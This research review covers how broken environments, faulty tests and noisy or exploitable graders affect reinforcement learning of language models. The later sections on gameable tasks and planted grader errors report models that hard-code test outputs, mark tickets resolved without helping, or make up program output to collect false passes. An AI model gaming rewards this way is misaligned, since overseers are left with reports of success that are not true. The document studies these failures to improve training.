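*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, which found that barely half of the tasks on newly generated websites could be completed, also tested the effect of repairing the sites. The researchers generated 500 sites for purposes such as shopping, banking and healthcare. One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse was $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on its product page. The "Add to cart" button changed the page but not the cart's contents, the cart page was missing, and no button could place the order.

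Their pipeline converts each site into a structured description of its pages, links, database records, tasks, and the buttons allowed to change the database. Programs look for dead links, unreachable pages and invalid database fields. Four language model checkers then examine layout, content, consistency between pages, and whether each task can be finished. When one checker finds a defect, the relevant others recheck the affected parts. The system first repairs defects that are severe or that cause others, then rechecks the surrounding pages. It stops once no critical defect remains and every task has a workable sequence of actions.

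The share of workable tasks rose from 48.6% to 94.8%. Simple programmed checks alone had raised it only to 53.2%. The pipeline uses its own feasibility checker during repair, so the researchers also tested the result with a separately written checker, and 92.9% of tasks passed. They also replayed a sample of tasks themselves, and 91.7% of those worked.

They then trained a network with fewer than 10 million parameters on 350 of the sites and tested it on three outside benchmarks, including a subset of WebArena. On the verified sites they tried two rewards. The first was mainly for finishing the task, and the second added partial credit for progress recorded in the database, such as putting the right product in the cart.

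| Training | WebArena subset | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sites | 12.4 | 29.6 | 38.9 |
| Verified sites, reward at the end | 14.7 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Verified sites, partial credit | 18.6 | 43.8 | 55.4 |

The researchers emphasise the gaps of 6.2, 14.2 and 16.5 points between the first and last rows, but these include the effect of partial credit. They don't specify whether the network trained on raw sites was rewarded only at the end in this test. If it was, verification accounts for 2.3, 7.6 and 9.6 points. The 2.3-point gain on WebArena is within the margin of error, while the other two are clearer.

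### How a broken task misleads training

Every attempt at an impossible task fails, even if the model does everything right. The researchers trained their network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a second model to predict how well each attempt should go. Suppose a model completes 60% of workable tasks and half of all tasks are impossible. If the predictor can't tell workable tasks from impossible ones, it predicts a score of 0.3 for every attempt, so each attempt at an impossible task scores 0.3 below the prediction. The update then makes the actions in that attempt less likely, even if they were sensible.

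This is less harmful than it sounds if all attempts fail equally. The probabilities of the available actions must add up to one, so training can't make all of them less likely. Over many attempts the penalties largely cancel, though they still add noise and use up training time. GRPO avoids the noise because a group of attempts that all get the same reward produces no update.

A broken environment does more damage when the penalty depends on what the model does. In the website experiment, the model lost 0.2 reward for each database update that the site rejected. On a site with a faulty checkout, a model that correctly clicked "place order" could lose 0.2, while one that browsed aimlessly would lose only a small penalty per step. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* gives a similar example from Auriel W's experience of training production models. A simulated customer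 database returns records that are several minutes old, so a sales agent acts sensibly on wrong information and loses reward. It learns to send routine emails and avoid the proper sales workflow. GRPO would not prevent this, because some rollouts would avoid the fault and score better.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* provides some evidence that broken tasks harm training beyond the attempts wasted on them. Without the feasibility checker, the share of workable tasks fell by a fifth, from 94.8% to 75.6%, but the trained network's success rate on unseen sites fell by a third, from 58.7% to 38.5%. An alternative explanation is that the lost tasks were the long workflows from which the network would have learned most.

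The researchers also put individual defects back into verified sites and retrained the network. Missing submit buttons, inaccessible forms and impossible success conditions caused the largest losses. Wrong prices and placeholder text were more common in raw sites but often did little harm. The number of defects in a collection is therefore a poor measure of how much it needs repair.

### Faulty tests in coding tasks

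The most direct evidence from language models concerns SWE-Gym, a collection of bug-fixing tasks from public repositories. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that, of the tasks its researchers judged, 55% had a test that rejects correct fixes. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. Filtering the original tasks by pass rate, as DeepSeek and others do, produced no such gain.

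The researchers explain that the errors that get through a pass-rate filter are the ones that affect the update. Suppose a bug report asks for an error message without specifying the wording, but the test accepts only the engineers' exact words. If every rollout words the message differently, they all fail and the filter drops the task. If two of eight rollouts happen to match, the filter keeps the task, and GRPO rewards those two over six equally good fixes. An audit can catch this error because it compares the test with the request, while the filter measures only the pass rate and can't distinguish this task from a hard one with a valid test.

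*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* leaves open whether the gain would hold at larger scale or for other models, and whether repairing faulty tasks is better than removing them. Gains of two or three points are modest given that more than half of the judged tasks were faulty, which suggests that models can learn a good deal from tasks whose tests are too strict.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) reports a starker difference. The researchers narrowed 36,884 candidate coding tasks to 2,699, or about 7%. Training on the screened tasks improved the model, while training on an unscreened pool left its performance unchanged. However, the final screen kept only tasks that a model solved one to three times in four attempts, so it removed tasks that were too easy or too hard along with broken ones. The comparison shows that task choice matters a lot, but not how much of the benefit came from fixing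 or removing errors.

*Agent World Model* (2026) reports an experiment that varied only the grader used to train models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The first grader was a language model that read the rollout. The second was a program that compared the database before and after the rollout. The third was a language model that read both the rollout and the program's findings. On the BFCL tool-use benchmark, models trained with the third grader scored 5 to 13 points higher than those trained with either of the others.

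The program alone graded less well than the language model alone in 8 of 12 comparisons across benchmarks and model sizes, which doesn't fit the researchers' summary that the language model was weakest. They note that faults in the environments can make the program reject successful attempts. An exact check is reliable only if the environment behaves as its author expected, so auditing the grader's code without running the environment can miss these wrongful rejections.

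### Environments aimed at a model's weaknesses

A developer can also adapt good environments instead of checking new ones. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) wraps an existing environment in code that changes the starting state, the available actions or what the model observes, while the original grader still scores the result. For example, if a model submits bug fixes without testing them, the wrapper can reject any submission until the model runs the tests. An automated system identifies a weakness in the model's rollouts, writes such a wrapper, and uses new rollouts to check that the changed task is challenging but solvable.

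In the main experiments, the model's weights stayed fixed. The system extracted written advice from the rollouts and stored it in a "skill bank" that the model could use later. The researchers compared three sources of environments, using 300 from each, by measuring the model's success on SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of skills | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No skills | 47.67 |
| 300 generated environments | 50.37 |
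| 300 original environments | 52.13 |
| 300 targeted environments | 54.79 |

Targeting did best, and its success rate was still rising at 300 environments while the other two had levelled off. But each set of 300 environments yielded only 15 skills, so the result depends on a small number of written notes. The lead of original environments over generated ones is also doubtful, because generated environments scored slightly higher in the main comparison (50.12% against 49.88%, with standard deviations of about two points).

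The targeted environments also took more compute to make, even though each source supplied the same number. They needed extra rollouts to diagnose the model and to test each wrapper, sometimes through several revisions. The other two sources might have done better with the same extra compute.

Huang and colleagues also ran a smaller test that updated the model's weights with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on targeted versions of ALFWorld scored 87.9% on familiar kinds of household task, compared with 81.4% after training on the originals. On unfamiliar kinds it scored 88.8%, slightly below the 89.6% from the originals. The test included no generated environments, so it supports targeting but doesn't show whether updating a model's weights on 300 carefully adapted environments improves it more than doing so on 300 cheap ones.

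### Broken tasks and gameable tasks

Like the usual checks on generated environments, most of these audits test whether an honest attempt can succeed. Neither the robot scenes' reachability check nor the website pipeline would detect a task that a model can also pass by cheating. Auriel W's examples include a coding agent that writes the expected test outputs into its program and a support agent that marks tickets as resolved without helping the customer. The environments in both examples could run without errors and be solvable honestly.

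*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* recommends hardening tests against patches that only look correct, but lists removing false positives as an open problem. The website researchers came closer to measuring the risk by comparing three ways of giving partial credit. A rule based on visible clicks and form entries gave high scores to many failed attempts. A language model grader did so less often, usually when the page looked right but the database was wrong. Credit based on the database matched real success best. However, the researchers scored existing rollouts with the three methods instead of training a model on each, so they didn't observe whether a model would learn to exploit the weaker methods.

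The measured gains from checking therefore come mostly from repairing or removing broken tasks, and they could overstate or understate the value of looking for exploits. The models used in the experiments add to this uncertainty. A navigation network or a web policy with 10 million parameters can't read a test file and work out how to cheat the tests, and the largest model in the grader comparison had 14 billion parameters. A frontier model might cope better with a confusing website but find many more exploits, so as models improve, fixing broken tasks might help less and fixing exploitable ones might help more.

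### Equal numbers without equal budgets

None of these experiments holds the total cost of building, checking and training constant. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) comes closest for construction. Each of its four generation methods used about 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments, and the best method led the strongest alternative by 1.3 to 2.4 points on three benchmarks. Each method generated 194 to 210 candidate tasks to get those 100. The researchers compared only verified sets. A fifth group, trained on all of the roughly 200 candidates from one method without verification, would have tested the tradeoff with a similar number of generation tokens.

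*ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports total compute for agents that operate desktop software. Its method used 138 to 153 GPU-hours, compared with 184 to 192 for reinforcement learning, and solved more tasks. It saves compute by collecting successful rollouts once and imitating them. Both methods use the same environments, so the comparison does not show the effect of checking environments.

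In the robot experiment, about 70% of candidate scenes passed validation, so 10,000 validated scenes required about 14,300 candidates. The validated scenes performed about as well as 17,000 raw scenes would have. By this rough estimate, validation saves money only if checking a scene costs less than about a fifth as much as generating one.

For websites, the missing comparison is between training on the 350 verified sites and training on 700 raw ones. The two sets should contain about the same number of workable tasks, so the comparison would show whether the impossible tasks in the larger set do lasting harm or only use up attempts. Counting the 18 minutes of checking and repair per site would also show which set was cheaper.

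## Training with graders that err at random

The case for cheap environments depends partly on the claim that grading errors average out over many tasks. Simple algebra supports this for truly random errors, but also shows that averaging them out takes more training. Experiments that flip rewards at random mostly give the same result. Wrong answer keys are a different problem because the errors they cause depend on what the model writes.

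### How much signal random errors leave

Let p be the false-positive rate, the chance that the grader passes a wrong attempt, and n the false-negative rate, the chance that it fails a right one. A right attempt then earns 1 − n on average and a wrong attempt earns p. The gap between them is

J = (1 − n) − p = 1 − p − n

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with correctness.

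| Errors each way | Average reward, right attempt | Average reward, wrong attempt | J | Updates needed (1/J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No number is enough |

The last column is based on the assumption that the average update's size is proportional to J, so a model needs 1/J times as many updates to improve by the same amount. If compute costs $2,400 per task, as Mechanize estimates, making up for error rates of 20% in each direction would cost another $1,600 per task.

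That may be too optimistic, because each update also has a random part that depends on which attempts the model sampled, and this part doesn't shrink with J. To keep the useful part as large relative to the random part as before, the trainer needs about 1/J² times as many attempts, which is 2.8 times as many at J = 0.6 and 25 times as many at J = 0.2.

Random errors also weaken the training signal more on hard tasks. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the average advantage of right attempts exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where J is the pass rate of right attempts minus that of wrong ones. Suppose the grader misjudges 20% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, these errors cut the difference in advantage to 60% of its error-free value. If the model is right only 10% of the time, they cut it to 41%, because 69% of the attempts that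 pass are wrong.

Measured error rates vary widely between graders. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that accepted no wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but rejected 10.4% of right ones, for a J of 0.90. A language model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, for a J of 0.50.

### Learning, standstill and reversal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how a model changes under such a grader. In the simplest version of their model, an attempt at a given task is either right or wrong. If w is the share of wrong attempts and η the learning rate, then under GRPO

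dw/dt = −η × (J/σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

Every factor except J is positive as long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the sign of J determines the direction of the average update. If J is positive, wrong attempts become rarer until they disappear. If J is zero, the average update is zero and the model only drifts. If J is negative, wrong attempts become more common until no right ones are left. Rad and colleagues describe the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

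The formula also shows that 1/J understates the delay late in training. If the grader never rejects right attempts, the share of wrong attempts eventually falls as 1/t², where t is the total training time, so cutting the share to a tenth requires multiplying t by about 3.2. If the grader sometimes rejects right attempts, the share eventually falls only as 1/t, and the same reduction requires multiplying t by ten.

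To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test results at chosen rates. The model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems before training. The table shows its average score over five runs of 1,410 updates each.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
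| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change fits the theory at every level of J. But the runs stopped after two passes through the data, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where the scores would have settled, so the experiment doesn't show that noisy and clean training end at the same score. After equal training, the model at J = 0.7 made 73% of the gain from clean training, and the two models at J = 0.3 made 40% and 23%. A lab that can't afford longer training would therefore get a worse model from noisy training.

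False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. The size of J/σ early in training explains this better than the prediction about late training that Rad and colleagues say it supports. That prediction favours the grader with no false negatives, which did worse. When the model is right 12.8% of the time, J/σ is about 1.6 for the grader that rejects 70% of right attempts and 0.7 for the one that accepts 70% of wrong attempts. In groups of eight, the strict grader's advantage is smaller than this, because it fails the whole group about 73% of the time and the model learns nothing from those groups.

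### Flipped rewards on 40% of questions

*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that a larger model could tolerate even more noise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems and, for a random share of the problems, reversed the reward of every attempt. With rewards reversed on 40% of the problems (J = 0.2), the model still reached a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% after clean training and about 5% before training. With 50% reversed (J = 0), training failed.

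The low starting score makes the noise look more harmless than it was. Lv and colleagues also trained the model with a reward that never checked the answer. It gave a fortieth of a point for each of 40 phrases, such as "we know that", and subtracted points for repetition. The model peaked at 70.21% before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. Most of the rise from 5% therefore didn't require checking answers. The model scored 5.64 points above that peak with clean grading, and 1.81 points above it, about a third as much, when grades were reversed on 40% of questions.

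Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly brings out reasoning habits the model acquired in pretraining, and that attempts with wrong answers often contain reasoning worth rewarding. If they are right, noise may do more damage when a lab is teaching a skill the model mostly lacks. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker at mathematics even with clean rewards, collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of questions. J was 0.4, so the formula predicts slower learning rather than collapse. But the formula describes only the average update, and a model that is seldom right gets a weak average signal that random variation could overwhelm.

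The tolerance for grader errors extended partly to open-ended questions, where Lv and colleagues used trained reward models as graders. GPT-4o compared the resulting models' answers to 200 questions. A grader with 85% accuracy gave a net advantage of only 4% over one with 75% accuracy, but 25% over one with 65%. These graders probably made systematic errors as well as random ones, and the least accurate one gave scores that varied little, so accuracy may not explain the whole difference.

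### Fixed budgets and flips within a group

Random errors can lower the final score even when J is well above zero. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points from independent flips, depending on the model. That study trained for a fixed number of passes, left out the usual cap on the size of each update, and added a KL penalty, which pulls the model toward its starting point. Restoring the cap in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points, so the training setup caused part of the loss.

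A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. Rad and colleagues show that a model trained with this penalty settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty's pull toward the starting point. A smaller J weakens only the reward's pull, so the model settles closer to where it began. More training on the same tasks then doesn't close the gap, although a weaker penalty might.

It also matters whether the errors affect whole groups or individual attempts. Gupta and Joshi describe a programming experiment by Plesner and colleagues in which reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of clean training. Reversing the rewards of 10% of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, arguing that flips within a group barely add noise because they leave some correct attempts rewarded.

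The greater harm from individual flips may come from groups that should be unanimous. If all eight attempts are right and the grader reverses the whole group, every attempt gets a reward of 0 and GRPO makes no update. If the grader instead flips each reward separately with a 10% chance, the group becomes mixed 57% of the time. If only one is flipped, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 even though it is as good as the other seven. These updates cancel on average, but they add noise on tasks where the model has nothing to learn. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups are unanimous, so this could happen often.

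### Correcting for known error rates

If a lab knows how often its grader errs, it can try to adjust for the errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. The backward correction replaces each reward r with

(r − p) / (1 − p − n)

If a grader fails 20% of right attempts and passes 20% of wrong ones, the corrected reward is 1.33 for a pass and −0.33 for a fail. A right attempt then earns 1 on average and a wrong one earns 0, as under a perfect grader. If both error rates are 40%, the corrected rewards are 3 and −2. The averages are still 1 and 0, but individual rewards are much further from them.

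The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, n, which a lab can estimate by having a second grader check a sample of rejected attempts. It gives passing attempts a weight of n and failing attempts a weight of n − 1. On average, correct attempts then get a weight of 0 and wrong ones a weight of −J, where J is 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. The expected update therefore points in the same direction as it would with error-free rewards.

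Cai and colleagues apply both corrections after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel them by subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation. But neither method can identify which verdicts were wrong. If error rates are the same for every task and the trainer subtracts the average reward, the backward correction only multiplies the update by 1/J, much like a higher learning rate. The forward weight is the reward minus (1 − n), so it replaces the group average with a fixed baseline.

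The corrections have still helped in some experiments. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the grader wrongly rejected certain answer formats. With real graders, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, challenge the idea that training tolerates noise. They started with a dataset from Shao and colleagues, who had replaced the answer keys with wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A model trained on those answers had scored nearly as well as one trained on correct keys. But when Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of the supposedly wrong answers, they found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and in other cases the checking software had failed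 to recognise equivalent answers.

To remove such cases, they asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem and checked the supposedly wrong keys against these lists, first using checking software and then using GPT-5 as a judge. They inspected 100 of the judge's decisions, added the errors they found to its instructions, and repeated the process until a new sample contained none. The filtering removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong keys.

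After training on these problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training with correct answer keys. It scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When Zhu and Kang mixed right and wrong keys, the average drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the keys wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong.

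Training on wrong answer keys narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, which single-attempt scores did not fully show. With several attempts at each problem, the model trained entirely on wrong keys solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model.

Zhu and Kang also tested five modified training algorithms with half the keys wrong, including *DAPO* and Cai and colleagues' forward correction. All five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys, and none was consistently better than ordinary GRPO with the same wrong keys. The forward correction failed even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rate. It assumes that every right attempt has the same chance of rejection, but the grader rejects all right attempts at problems with wrong keys and none at the others.

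In their second experiment, they studied errors made by people. They took 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had one researcher correct each task and another check the correction. They found errors in 372 tasks, or 62%. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original tasks than when trained on the corrected ones. This is some of the most direct evidence for auditing, since the two sets had the same number of tasks and the models were much larger than in most such experiments. It doesn't show whether training on several thousand uncorrected tasks would have worked as well as training on 600 corrected ones.

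### Why flips and wrong keys have different effects

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two sets of results by pointing out that they concern different kinds of noise. Calculating J for a single problem shows the difference. If the key is wrong, every right attempt fails, so n is 1 and J equals −p, which becomes more negative the more often the model's wrong attempts match the key.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 35%, and other wrong answers 25%. If the key contains that particular wrong answer, 35 of every 60 wrong attempts pass and J is −0.58. Training then reinforces a mistake the model already tends to make. If the key contains an arbitrary number that the model never writes, every attempt fails and GRPO makes no update. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* also says that a wrong label affects training only if the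 model can produce attempts that match it.

When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for a problem, J for that problem was −1, which is even worse. But the reversed reward went to every wrong answer, so it didn't favour any one mistake. The wrong attempts at different problems probably had little in common, while sound reasoning earned a reward on the other 60% of problems. Mistakes drawn from the model itself are more likely to share a cause, such as a habit of ignoring a condition in the question, so training on one can strengthen the others. Zhu and Kang found signs of this in training. The model earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the right ones, and its answers became less varied.

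Arbitrary keys can do harm, though. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers for all the keys, the model finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score. In nearly every group, all the attempts must have failed, so the few updates came from attempts that matched a key by luck. One lucky attempt in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, and the data had no correct keys to counteract the lucky guesses.

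The titles of the two papers suggest a larger disagreement than their results show. Lv and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8 points on MATH-500 with 40% of rewards reversed, and Zhu and Kang measured a loss of a little over 3 with half the answer keys wrong. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the models and algorithms differed. Both losses are small compared with the total gain from training, but larger than the gains of a point or two in many of the experiments on the number of environments.

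Training with real graders may go worse than the random-error model predicts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If the 81% judge had made random errors equally often in both directions, J would have been 0.62 and the model should have improved. The judge's errors were probably not random, and some may have been exploitable.

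### Gains from random rewards

One finding seems to contradict the formula. Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers and raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. J is zero for unrelated rewards, so the model shouldn't have improved. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME problems.

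Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gains. Shao and colleagues attribute them to the cap on update size, which they think amplifies the model's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues argue that the cap's effect is too small to explain the gains. They also found gains in other model families, which they attribute to the strength of the starting model.

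This unresolved dispute affects much of the evidence on noise. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. If Qwen models improve on MATH-500 under almost any reward, a small gap between noisy and clean training on that benchmark is weak evidence that noise is harmless. This objection applies less to Rad and colleagues' experiment, since their Qwen model gained only 0.6 points on programming problems when J was zero. Zhu and Kang's tests included two competitions held after their model's weights were last updated, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain all their results.

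## Training with graders that err in a pattern

When a grader's errors follow a pattern, a model can learn to cause or avoid them, which changes the grader's error rate during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by planting errors in an exact grader. They could therefore track the true reward alongside the proxy reward, which developers with real graders usually can't do.

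### Decimal sums with planted errors

Each task was a sum of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with the DAPO algorithm. Each step used 64 new questions with four rollouts per question, so a run covered 32,000 questions. They set the difficulty so that the models answered about 20% of questions correctly at the start and about 90% after training with an exact grader.

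Some of the planted errors were false negatives. One version of the grader rejected right answers if the response contained a common piece of formatting code, and another rejected them if the response lacked that code. Other versions produced false positives by accepting near misses or any response that contained a particular word. The right answer to the sum above is 79.637. A grader with a 10% tolerance would accept anything from about 71.7 to 87.6, and one with a 100% tolerance would accept anything from 0 to about 159.3.

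The table shows the percentage of right answers on 500 new questions.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| A random half of wrong answers pass | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| A random half of right answers fail | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Right answers fail if they contain the formatting code | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Right answers fail if they lack the code | 85.1 | 84.6 |
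| Answers within 10% pass | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Answers within 100% pass | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Any response containing "Certainly" passes | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Any response containing "python" passes | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Patterned false negatives mostly just delayed learning. The model first dropped the format that the grader rejected, and then learned from correct rewards. This worked even when the grader rejected every right answer written in English and almost nothing passed at first. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that misled the language detector. But OLMo didn't always catch up within 500 steps. When the grader rejected right answers that lacked the formatting code, OLMo finished nine points below the clean result. A model also has to be able to avoid the error, so it can't learn a subject from a grader that rejects every right answer in that subject.

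When the grader rewarded near misses, true accuracy rose and then plateaued well below the clean result. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass. The answers in almost every group then received the same reward, so the updates nearly stopped.

Models trained with the trigger word "Certainly" began their responses with it and then reasoned mostly correctly, so their accuracy plateaued. Models trained with the trigger word "python" wrote a short program they could not run and then made up its output. Their accuracy collapsed to well below where it had started.

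A plateau may also do less lasting damage than a collapse. Given 16 attempts per question, the Qwen model trained with "Certainly" solved 90% of questions at least once, compared with 91% for the cleanly trained model and 4% for the one trained with "python". The untrained Qwen model solved 94% when sampled less randomly than in training, so clean training seems to have made the model more reliable without teaching it to solve more of these sums.

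The theory of random errors doesn't predict the collapse. The grader with the "python" flaw passed every right answer, so J, the pass rate of right attempts minus that of wrong ones, couldn't fall below zero. In that case the theory predicts that training stalls at worst. But the theory treats all wrong attempts alike. In this experiment, made-up program outputs always passed, while careful arithmetic sometimes gave a wrong answer and failed, so the update favoured making up outputs.

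Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse when they repeated the main experiments with three random seeds, and again with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Conditional advantage

To explain why one word caused a plateau and the other a collapse, the researchers measured whether attempts containing a trigger tend to be better or worse than the rest. They call this the trigger's conditional advantage:

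C(t) = sum of A* over attempts containing t / number of attempts containing t

Here t is the trigger, and A* is an attempt's GRPO advantage when an accurate grader scores the group.

Suppose four of eight attempts are right. The true mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each right attempt has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. Phrase A appears in one right attempt and three wrong ones. Its conditional advantage, the average over the attempts that contain it, is (1 − 3) / 4, or −0.5. Phrase B appears in three right attempts and one wrong one, so its conditional advantage is +0.5.

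Now suppose that a flawed grader passes every attempt containing the phrase, along with all right answers.

| | Phrase A | Phrase B |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional advantage | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Attempts that pass | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Advantage that training gives attempts with the phrase | +0.38 | +0.77 |
| Accuracy of attempts with the phrase | 25% | 75% |

Training makes either phrase more common. If the model comes to use phrase B every time and nothing else changes, its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. Every attempt then passes, so learning stops. If it comes to use phrase A every time, its accuracy falls to 25%, and the reward no longer does anything to stop it from falling further.

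The trigger's frequency before training also matters, because the flawed grader can reward only what the model already writes. Egashira and colleagues tested this by training a separate OLMo model with each of about 60 three-word trigger phrases. They chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses. The table shows four of the phrases.

| Kind of phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
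|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats part of the instructions | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
| Announces a check of the work | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| Describes adding to a running total | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| Describes the first addition | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or rare at first, because learning to add correctly also made the model use them more often. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at first, but faded away harmlessly if they were rare. With the phrase from the instructions, the model ended up repeating its prompt instead of answering.

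The first two phrases in the table have almost the same conditional advantage, so the difference in their results probably comes from frequency. A group of four attempts contains the phrase about 42% of the time when its frequency is 12.8%, and about 22% of the time when its frequency is 5.9%. In groups without the phrase, training rewards only correct arithmetic, and the phrase's advantage shrinks as honest attempts succeed more often. Gupta and Joshi say that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The four examples don't fit this formula, however, since the rare phrase with a negative conditional advantage did less harm than either phrase with a positive one.

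Conditional advantage helps explain outcomes, but to calculate it in advance, a developer would need an accurate grader and a list of suspected triggers. The measured values are also only correlations in the untrained model's responses, and the behaviour that goes with a word may change during training.

### Why an error rate measured in advance can mislead

The near-miss grader accepted answers on both sides of the right one. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting near misses only above the right answer or only below it. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, so the grader started with a lower error rate. But the models ended up less accurate than with the two-sided range, and the difference was especially large for OLMo.

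The researchers suggest that a grader that accepts a one-sided range of answers pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the model's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. If the grader accepts anything from 90 to 110, the model does best when its answers center on 100, and it passes nearly every time. If the grader accepts only 100 to 110, the same model passes about half the time. It would pass about 90% of the time if its answers centered on 105, so training rewards it for overestimating.

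The same flaw can also affect models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during the arithmetic runs, so that flaw had no effect on it. Rewarding near misses hurt it more than it hurt the base models, and its accuracy collapsed at all but the tightest tolerance. The researchers think this is because the model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them created little pressure to improve.

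Some patterns are hard to exploit even for a model that encounters them often. Accepting any response whose length fell within a certain range only delayed most runs, probably because the models couldn't control response length precisely. The exceptions were runs where the range was wide or near the length the model would have used anyway.

Models are also less likely to exploit a flaw that works only some of the time. When "python" earned a false pass half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was close to normal. Careful arithmetic that is right 90% of the time earns more reward than a trick that works half the time. When the trick worked 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about step 100 and ended somewhat below the clean result. This is somewhat reassuring about language model graders that a trick fools only occasionally.

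### Mixing in an accurate grader

An accurate grader may be too expensive to use on every attempt, so Egashira and colleagues tested using one on only some training steps. When they used it on every tenth step, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. With the "python" flaw, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and they had to use the accurate grader on every second step to prevent it.

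In most cases, the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so they passed under both graders. The flawed grader then passed everything, so nearly all further learning came from the accurately graded steps. With accurate grading on one step in ten, the other nine would contribute little while still using compute for rollouts. Training on the accurately graded steps alone might work almost as well, and would be a useful comparison.

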